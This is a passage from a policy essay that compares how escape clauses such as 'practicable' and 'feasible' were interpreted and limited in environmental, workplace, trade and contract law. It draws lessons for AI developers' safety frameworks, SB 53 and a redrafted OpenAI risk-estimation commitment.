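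The ruling's effect on storm sewers is disputed. San Francisco's plant treats sewage and rainwater together, while the "practicable" duty covers separate storm sewers under another part of the Act. CEAC (2025), an association of California county engineers, reported that the state's water boards did not think the ruling applied to permits for large storm-sewer systems. But *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026), by Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm that represented San Francisco, reports that California's regional boards have stopped including terms like those at issue in the ruling in discharge permits, and that EPA has dropped them in New Hampshire and Massachusetts. According to Jansma's law-firm commentary, *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?* (2026), private plaintiffs still appeared to be enforcing them in June 2026.

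An end-result term limits the value of an escape clause, because a city can't defend itself for polluting a bay by saying that it did what was practicable. Without such a term, clean water depends on whether the regulator ordered the right actions. Regulators know fairly well how to stop mud from washing off a building site, but nobody yet has a comparable list of actions that would make an advanced AI model safe. A law that could only prescribe actions would therefore work poorly for AI. But the Court was interpreting particular words in the Clean Water Act, and its decision would not prevent a legislature from clearly prohibiting a dangerous result.

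### How far the comparison with safety frameworks goes

California's SB 53 resembles EPA's 1999 rule in that no official has to approve the framework a developer writes for itself. The judges' 2003 criticism applies equally to SB 53, because a developer might misjudge its own model and promise too little.

But a court could not strike down SB 53 for the same reason. EPA's rule failed because the judges could compare it with a separate duty Congress had placed on cities to reduce pollution as far as practicable. SB 53 contains no general duty to reduce catastrophic risk as far as practicable, so a judge has nothing to compare a weak framework with. The EU AI Act is a closer parallel because it requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have written in their own documents.

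American cities need a permit to discharge stormwater, but developers don't need one to release an AI model. Private citizens can sue a polluter who violates a permit, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Stormwater officials can compare hundreds of similar cities to see what is practicable. Officials assessing a frontier AI company can compare it with only a few rivals, which keep much of the relevant evidence private.

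### "Reasonably practicable" in British workplaces

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Before the Act, judges had given the phrase a demanding meaning in mining cases.

The best-known case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure, but excused them from paying damages if avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to support every road in all its mines. The Court of Appeal replied that the Board only had to support the roads that needed it, and that it had not shown why it could not have made this one safe.

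Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". An owner isn't to blame for a danger nobody could have known about, but one who never considered the risk can't use the rarity of accidents as a defence.

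Employers sometimes win under this test. In *Marshall v. Gotham* (1954), the roof of a gypsum mine fell because of a rare, hidden fault in the rock. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the owner had not broken the law by leaving out extra props, which would have given doubtful protection against such an unusual danger.

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, if prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a real risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in a criminal case, where the accused normally doesn't have to prove anything. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2002, partly because employers know much more than prosecutors about their own workplaces and what a precaution would have involved. The EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar imbalance of knowledge when it interpreted "appropriate" data security.

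### The gross disproportion test with numbers

British judges rarely put figures into this test, but regulators sometimes do. In the numerical version, an employer may omit a precaution only if C > D × N × V, where C is the cost of the precaution, N is the number of deaths it should prevent, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and D is the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit that the cost may reach.

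Suppose dust in a factory gives each of 200 workers a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of developing a fatal lung disease, or one expected death every ten years. Let V be £2 million and D be 3, and suppose that each precaution lasts ten years and the factory adds them in order.

| Precaution | Cost | Deaths prevented | Benefit | Required if benefits must exceed costs? | Required if D = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
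| Better ventilation | £500,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Enclose the machines | £1.5 million | 0.3 | £600,000 | No | Yes |
| Replace the production line | £8 million | 0.15 | £300,000 | No | No |

The test matters for the second precaution, which costs 2.5 times its benefit. That is disproportionate, but not grossly so. The courts have never fixed a value for D. In evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the British regulator suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and about 10 for high risks to the public.

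The result also depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the employer persuades a court that each worker's yearly chance of disease is only 1 in 6,000, the benefit of enclosing the machines falls to £200,000. The cost is then 7.5 times the benefit, and the employer may leave the machines open. An inspector can check the employer's estimate against medical records from many factories.

No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and the disaster it guards against would do $100 billion of damage. If the safeguard reduces the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, it is worth $100 million, and the developer clearly must adopt it. If it reduces the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it is worth $1 million, and even multiplying that value by 10 would not make the safeguard necessary. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the size of the reduction.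 Making the developer prove its estimate would help, but a judge might have little basis for rejecting an optimistic one.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission considered the British phrase an unlawful escape clause. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", but allowed member states to make a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. In case C-127/05, the Commission argued that Britain had gone beyond this exception by excusing employers whenever a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble. The British government replied that employers had a strict duty with a narrow defense, and pointed to the country's good safety record.

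The Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British phrase fell short of what the directive required. The court did not find that the phrase makes no difference, and in the factory example workers would be safer if the employer had to replace the production line. Still, the case suggests that a qualifier can survive a legal challenge when the law keeps the excuse narrow and makes the employer prove that it applies.

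### "Feasible" in American workplaces

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on workers' exposure to toxic substances. Each limit must protect workers from serious harm to their health "to the extent feasible", even if they are exposed throughout their working lives.

In 1978 OSHA set limits in textile mills on cotton dust, which causes brown lung, a disabling disease. Manufacturers argued that the agency should have shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981).

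Justice William Brennan began with the dictionary, which defined "feasible" as "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it chose the word. It had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable, so OSHA could not strike a different balance. Brennan also pointed out that this statute, unlike others such as a flood-control law, did not explicitly call for comparing benefits with costs.

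Cost still mattered, because a limit isn't feasible if it would ruin the industry. OSHA had to show that textile manufacturing as a whole could pay for the changes and remain competitive, and the Court accepted its evidence. The Court did not accept a part of the rule that guaranteed the pay of workers who had to change jobs because they could not wear a respirator, since OSHA had not adequately explained how the guarantee related to health.

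On this reading, the factory in the earlier example might have to replace its production line if the industry could afford it, even though the cost is almost 27 times the benefit. OSHA would first have to show that the remaining risk was significant, a condition the Court had imposed a year earlier in a case about benzene. After the first two precautions, each worker would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of fatal disease, or about 4.5 in 1,000 over 45 years. The leading opinion in the benzene case gave 1 in 1,000 as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant, so the factory's risk would probably qualify.

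The cotton dust rule also gives a reason to be skeptical when companies predict that a safeguard will cost too much. In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that mills had complied for much less than OSHA had forecast, as they replaced old machinery with faster equipment that also produced less dust. AI developers might likewise find cheaper safeguards once they have to look for them, but one case can't show how often this happens.

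### Who had to prove what

| | City storm sewers | British workplaces | US limits on toxic substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | "Maximum extent practicable" | "So far as is reasonably practicable" | "To the extent feasible" |
| Who must justify the level of protection | Nobody for small cities under the 1999 rule; the regulator since 2017 | The employer | The regulator, when it sets a limit |
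| Yardstick | No national definition | Gross disproportion between cost and risk | What the industry is capable of doing |
| Time to a settled meaning | Still unsettled after 39 years | 38 years from the 1911 mining law to *Edwards*; already settled when the 1974 Act passed | 11 years |

The American workplace standard is the strictest of the three as written, but OSHA has to do a lot of work before the standard applies. In 1989 the agency tried to set or update exposure limits for 428 substances at once. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the new limit was feasible. Many of OSHA's limits still date from the early 1970s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to complete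 a safety or health standard.

The British test demands less of an employer in any one case, but it covers every danger at work, even if no regulator has written a rule about it. For a fast-changing technology, this could matter more than how strict the word is. An AI regulator with OSHA's burden of proof might still be collecting evidence about one model after the developer had replaced it several times.

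The table also suggests that the choice between "practicable" and "feasible" explains little. Both can mean "capable of being done", yet storm sewers got almost no national standard under "practicable", while textile mills had to spend large sums under "feasible". British judges interpreted "reasonably practicable" strictly, even though "reasonably" softens the term. So the third view is right that the interpreter matters a great deal, but an outside interpreter wasn't enough in the stormwater cases, where the Ninth Circuit insisted that someone review the cities' programs but left the level of protection to the regulators.

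### Settled meanings and weak enforcement

A demanding interpretation protects people only if somebody enforces it. After the Arizona case, Harrop wrote in *Municipal separate storm sewer systems* that EPA's program had not required cities to meet measurable goals and was "just beginning to show some progress". In 2008 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, concluded that stormwater regulation needed radical changes. One of its concerns was how much discretion the rules gave dischargers to write their own plans and monitor themselves.

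The Court of Appeal of England and Wales acknowledged in *R v. F Howe & Son* (1998) that fines for safety offenses were too low. But judges there had no guideline systematically linking those fines to a company's turnover until 2016, more than 40 years after the Health and Safety at Work Act. SB 53 has the weakness that guideline was meant to correct, because it caps fines at $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size.

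Prosecutions are also uncommon. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace regulator, completed about 250 in 2023/24, when employers reported more than 60,000 injuries. Many injuries involve no offense, and inspectors can order improvements without going to court, so those figures alone don't prove that enforcement is weak. But most employers decide what is reasonably practicable without having to defend the decision before a judge.

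American inspectors have even more workplaces to cover. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, calculated in 2024 that federal OSHA had enough inspectors to visit each workplace under its authority once every 186 years. The federation campaigns for stricter enforcement, and OSHA concentrates on dangerous workplaces, but a typical employer can still expect never to be inspected.

OSHA has even declined to apply the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" to its own noise standard. The standard requires employers to use "feasible" engineering or administrative controls, such as quieter machines or shorter shifts, before relying on ear protectors. But since 1983 the agency has generally told inspectors not to cite employers who use ear protectors instead, as long as the protectors are effective and cost less than the controls, and the noise is below a certain level. In October 2010 OSHA proposed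 to interpret "feasible" in the noise standard as "capable of being done", the meaning the Court had adopted in 1981. Employers objected to the expense, and OSHA withdrew the proposal in January 2011.

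## Drafting that has limited escape clauses in other fields

Congress left regulators and judges to decide what "practicable" requires of storm sewers. Drafters in other fields have built limits into the escape clause itself, such as a shrinking quota, an expiry date, a charge for using the clause, an external standard or a duty to give reasons. These limits have had some successes, but several left an easier way to avoid the obligation, which people soon found.

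### Shrinking quotas for methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil before planting. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas for most purposes from 2005, and developing countries from 2015. A country could still request an exemption for a "critical" use. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, the country had to determine that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no "technically and economically feasible" alternative. It also had to minimize the use, draw on existing stocks first and show that it was working on substitutes.

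These words are about as vague as those in AI commitments, but the procedure made the exemption stricter. A country asked for a specific number of tonnes for a named use, a panel of outside experts recommended an amount, and the treaty's members approved an amount for a particular year. The panel, known as TEAP, started from the amount last approved, and countries had agreed to avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts for developed countries.

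| Year | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |

Approvals fell by 97 percent in the first ten years. The members cut requests by only 14 to 20 percent in the years shown up to 2013, so most of the decline came from countries asking for less each time, perhaps because substitutes had improved or because they expected larger requests to fail. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* shows the American authorization falling from 37 percent of the country's baseline in 2005 to 2.2 percent in 2013. By 2025 the only remaining exemption was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in Canada, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) says that no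 country requested one in 2026.

The members still took two decades to end the methyl bromide exemptions, which they had described as "limited, temporary derogations" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*. One weakness was the first test a country had to meet. Market disruption was enough, whereas for the refrigerants and propellants phased out earlier, a country had to show that a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. The members also did not ask TEAP to review whether a country had judged market disruption correctly.

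The rule about stocks was also weak in practice. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the American exemption for 2005, yet the United States acquired another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. TEAP notes that private owners may not make their stocks available for critical uses. It also warns that a falling quota doesn't prove farmers had switched to alternatives, because some were using up old supplies.

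The largest gap was a separate, uncapped exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating logs before export. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, half of what the members had approved for critical uses in 2005. Only the United States classes soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine use. Other governments treated it as a capped use and phased it out. According to TEAP, up to 1,476 tonnes went to American nurseries under the quarantine label in 2009. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the same problem, since a strict rule achieves little if the party it binds can reclassify the activity.

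An AI version would need a measurable quantity to limit and an outside body that could see the logs and refuse a request. For example, a developer might be allowed to leave 10 percent of its AI agents' working hours without live monitoring in one year, 5 percent in the next and none after that. Such a quota would limit harm less reliably than one on ozone-depleting chemicals. Damage to the ozone layer grows roughly with the tonnes released, so halving the quota roughly halves the damage, but a single unmonitored agent could cause a disaster within a quota of any size.

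### Emergency permits for banned insecticides

EU pesticide law has an escape clause with a time limit but no quota. Under Article 53 of the pesticides regulation, a member state may "in special circumstances" permit an unauthorized product for up to 120 days if a danger "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". The member state grants the permit itself and then informs the European Commission and the other member states.

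In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, and in 2018 it extended the ban to all outdoor uses. The European Court of Auditors counted 206 emergency authorizations for these three substances between 2013 and 2019. Fifteen countries granted them in 2018, and ten did so in 2019. The 120-day limit on each authorization had little effect. Farmers buy seed already coated with the insecticide, so one authorization was long enough for a sowing season, and the government could issue another the next year.

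Governments were supposed to report on their search for alternatives, but 43 of the 73 notifications they sent in 2018 and 2019 contained no information about it. When the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, examined the permits that seven countries had granted in 2017, it found that four of the countries had suitable alternatives or could not justify the danger scientifically. The Commission asked those four to stop granting certain permits. Lithuania and Romania continued until the Commission legally obliged them to stop in February 2020.

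In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (C-162/21, 2023), a case about Belgium's emergency permits for treated sugar beet and vegetable seeds, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 53 is an exception and that courts must therefore read it strictly. The article exempts governments from the general rule that a product needs authorization, but it does not mention the separate power to ban treated seeds, so an emergency permit could not override such a ban.

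The ruling settled the scope of the escape clause, but not what counts as an emergency. The Belgian court had also asked whether "special circumstances" could include a danger that is foreseeable, common or even cyclical. The Court of Justice found no need to answer that question, although it was the most relevant one for permits renewed every spring. Weeks later, governments were asking whether the ruling covered other uses of banned substances, and the Commission had no final position, according to the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case, complained that Finland had promised no new permits for 2024 but had left those for 2023 in place. Agence Europe's *Neonicotinoids, Belgian Council of State annuls Belgium’s abusive derogations* reported that the Belgian court annulled the permits in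 October 2023, about five years after the government began issuing them.

EFSA has since been working on the problem of repeated authorizations, and its presentation on new protocols for judging emergency permits lists avoiding them for the same combination of pest and crop (EFSA, 2025). The Montreal Protocol treats emergencies more strictly than Article 53 does. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after simply giving notice, but the experts then evaluate that use against the ordinary criteria for critical uses.

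For AI, the most useful part of the Belgian case is that the judges confined the escape clause to one named duty. A safety framework could state that its exceptions apply to the method of assessment, for example, and never to a ban on releasing a model above a certain threshold. The text would also have to limit repeated use of an exception.

### Federal AI waivers and a deadline that moved

US agencies that use AI have had a waiver system with a named official since March 2024, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum required safeguards such as testing and human oversight for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a specific system after deciding in writing that applying it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could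 not delegate this decision, had to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and had to keep a central record. Agencies also had to publish summaries of the waivers.

This is a much better escape clause than "where appropriate" because it identifies a person, a system and a reason, and it creates a record before anyone complains. The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons also has a named official, but the Directive doesn't require a published summary.

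Agencies that needed more time could ask the budget office to extend the December 1, 2024 deadline by up to a year. The government's combined inventory for that year listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and the office granted extensions for about 200 of them. The rules did not apply to harmless uses such as sorting email, so extensions were common among the systems that most needed safeguards.

An extension granted for the full year would have run out on December 1, 2025. But in April 2025 the new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 2026 to apply a revised set of safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The new deadline gave every agency more time, including those that had never justified needing it. An expiry date limits the official who grants an exception, but that official's superiors can still rewrite the rule.

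M-25-21 kept the written waiver but also left agencies a less demanding alternative, because AI is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. For example, an agency's software might score benefit claims while a clerk makes the final decision. If the agency concludes that the clerk's judgment is the principal basis, it needs no waiver, even if the clerk nearly always follows the score. A low number of waivers could therefore mean that agencies are complying, or that they are classifying too few systems as high-impact.

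AI developers could adopt recorded waivers quickly, and Anthropic already has an officer who rules on what its policy means. Making the waivers expire would be harder, because a company that can renew its own waivers may keep renewing them, as happened with the neonicotinoid permits. Someone outside the company would therefore have to approve any renewal.

### A price that rises with time

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a country temporarily restrict imports that are seriously injuring one of its industries, but limits how long the restriction can last and how soon it can be repeated. A restriction can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the country must relax it at regular intervals if it lasts more than a year. Afterwards the country generally can't restrict the same product again for as long as the first restriction lasted, or for two years if that is longer.

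Under a special rule for restrictions of 180 days or less, a country can't introduce another on the same product if it introduced one within the past year or has used more than two in the past five years. A similar rule would have forced a government that issued a neonicotinoid permit every spring to stop in the fourth year.

The duty to compensate exporters or face equivalent retaliation can also be powerful, as the American steel tariffs show. In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent, planned to last three years and a day. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs that December, about 16 months early.

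If imports have risen in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules, however, exporters can't retaliate for the first three years, so a government can protect an industry until after the next election before it owes anything. Even a restriction that breaks the rules may survive for a year or two while the case is heard, as the steel tariffs did, and a government that loses doesn't have to compensate exporters for their losses in the meantime.

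The WTO Agreement on Safeguards bans one method governments had used to avoid the formal escape clause. In the 1980s they often pressed exporters to limit their own shipments "voluntarily", as Japan did with cars sold in the United States. The agreement still leaves anti-dumping duties available, and since 1995 WTO members have opened several thousand anti-dumping investigations but only a few hundred safeguard investigations.

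Nobody can retaliate against an AI developer in this way, so the consequence of using an escape clause would have to be automatic. It could be a payment or a delay. In the earlier example, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue loses $3.8 million for each week it delays a launch. If skipping an assessment saves it two weeks, it gains $7.6 million, and a $1 million fee won't stop it. An automatic two-week launch delay would cancel that gain for a company of any size. It would also give outsiders time to examine the model. A delay would work badly for a model already in use inside the company, because there is no launch to hold back.

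### Yardsticks in Delaware contracts

When a large company buys a small drug or device maker, it often pays part of the price at once and the rest only if the product reaches certain milestones. The sellers worry that the buyer will neglect the product to avoid paying the rest, so the contract requires the buyer to use "commercially reasonable efforts". Many of these contracts define the phrase by comparing the buyer's efforts either with those of similar companies or with the buyer's own usual practice.

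Three recent cases in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, don't support the idea that the outside comparison binds the buyer more tightly, even though a company can't lower that standard by behaving badly.

| Buyer and product | Yardstick | Possible later payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalon, an antibody for inflammatory diseases | A company with similar resources and expertise | $400 million | Buyer won in 2024, and again on appeal |
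| Alexion, an antibody for autoimmune diseases | Similar companies developing similar products | $800 million | Buyer lost in 2024; damages of about $181 million for abandoning the drug |
| Johnson & Johnson, Auris's surgical robot | Its own priority medical devices | $2.35 billion | Buyer lost in 2024, with an award of over $1 billion, later reduced in part |

In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the buyer stopped developing the antibody for a disease of the esophagus after disappointing trials. The sellers had to show that a similar company would have continued. No real company was in quite the same position, so the judge considered what a reasonable one would have done. Such a company may drop a drug that looks unlikely to be profitable.

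The same kind of standard helped the sellers in their case against Alexion. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in 2021, promised investors savings from the merger and ended the antibody program. The judge found that a similar company without those merger targets would have continued the program. An external standard can therefore exclude reasons peculiar to the party making the decision, such as a promise to its investors. For an AI developer, a launch date announced to investors might be such a reason.

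Johnson & Johnson lost the most under a standard based on its own conduct. It had promised to put the same effort into the robot that it usually put into priority devices. The judge found that the company had instead made the robot compete with a struggling in-house project and then combined the two. The clause was demanding because it referred to the company's priority products, and the sellers could prove the breach from the company's own records. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling but overturned the part of the award based on an implied duty rather than on the efforts clause.

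These three cases are too few, and their facts too different, to establish which yardstick is better, but they suggest that a comparison is only as useful as the evidence for it. If an AI clause referred to "comparable developers", such evidence would be scarce, and the standard would fall if those developers all cut their testing. A promise to give a safety problem the same staff and computing power as a priority product might be easier to check, but someone would still need access to the records and a reason to pursue a dispute. Auris's sellers, for example, had more than $2 billion at stake and waited almost seven years from the sale for the appeal ruling.

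### Reasons that nobody has to accept

The UK Corporate Governance Code lets a listed company depart from any of its detailed provisions, provided it explains why. For example, the code says a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company's board. A company can still lawfully do this if it gives its reasons in the annual report. Shareholders then decide whether the reasons are good enough. The approach, known as "comply or explain", dates from the Cadbury report of 1992.

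Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, so the duty to explain may have discouraged some departures. But companies often explained their departures in standard phrases that could have applied to any company, and in roughly one case in six they gave no explanation. The researchers found little sign that investors distinguished good explanations from poor ones.

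In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies departing from the code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than the others, including those that complied fully. This is good evidence for flexible rules, at least in corporate governance, where one structure doesn't suit every company. It also means that a company's explanation for departing from the code is informative to anyone who reads it.

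The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, now expects a company that departs from it to explain the background, give a clear rationale and describe the effect. If the departure is temporary, the company should also say when it expects to comply. This makes an empty explanation easier to spot. But the regulator does not approve the reasons, and shareholders may not care about a risk that falls on other people.

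SB 53's duty to justify changes to a framework has the same weakness, and there is no shareholder vote to enforce it. The neonicotinoid notifications had a section for research too, and governments often left out that information and still kept the permit. A duty to give reasons needs someone with the power to reject them, or at least a rule that the exception doesn't take effect until the form is complete.

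### Redrafting OpenAI's sentence

OpenAI's sentence reads, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". A version with all five devices could look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

1. OpenAI will estimate every systemic risk it has identified before it releases a model or uses one on a large scale internally. It will use published risk tiers unless an exception under this clause is in force.
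2. An exception permits another written method of estimating one category of risk. It never permits OpenAI to omit the estimate or to release a model whose risk is unacceptable.
3. OpenAI's head of safety must sign the exception, and an outside reviewer must approve it. It lasts 180 days, covers at most four releases, and can be renewed once, for two more releases.
4. OpenAI must prove that it has given the problem at least the staff and computing power it usually gives a priority product, and that no comparable developer has published a workable set of tiers.
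5. Each release under an exception must wait 14 days after OpenAI gives an outside assessor access to the model. OpenAI pays the assessor.
6. The exception takes effect only when OpenAI publishes it, with its reasons, the substitute method and the date by which it expects to use tiers.

OpenAI would need the exception immediately, because it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. If the reviewer approved one on January 1, 2027, OpenAI could release four models by the end of June while estimating manipulation risk in some other way. It could release two more by late December if the reviewer agreed to a renewal. After that, it would need tiers for manipulation before releasing another model.

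| Dispute | Original sentence | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI estimate the risk at all? | Unclear | Yes |
| Who decides that tiers won't work? | OpenAI | OpenAI's head of safety and an outside reviewer |
| How long can it go without tiers? | No limit | 360 days and six releases |
| Can the public tell that it used the exit? | Not necessarily | Yes, before the exit takes effect |
| Did it try hard enough to develop tiers? | No yardstick | Arguable, but OpenAI has to prove it |
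| Is the danger a "systemic risk"? | OpenAI decides | OpenAI still decides |
| Is an updated model a new release? | Unclear | Still unclear |
| Is the estimate any good? | OpenAI decides | OpenAI decides, except that an outsider assesses releases under an exception |

The redraft would shift some disputes to the meaning of other terms. A company that didn't want to estimate a risk could decide that the risk was not "foreseeable and material", and so not systemic. It could call a new model an update, as Google did with Deep Think, or keep its internal use just below a "large scale". Drafters could add a rule for each of these, for instance by treating a model as new if its benchmark scores rise by more than a set amount, but each rule would also have borderline cases.

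The deadline could also produce bad tiers. If nobody knows how to measure manipulation by December 2027, OpenAI would have to stop releasing models or publish tiers that meant little, and it would be under great pressure to publish. Karnofsky's objection to firm commitments applies here too. The reviewer could be allowed to grant one last extension, but OpenAI would then have a reason to wait for it instead of doing the research.

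Someone would also have to choose the reviewer. If OpenAI could dismiss a strict one, the approval requirement would soon do little to limit the company. As long as the clause is in a document OpenAI writes, the company could also delete it and publish a justification within 30 days, as SB 53 allows.
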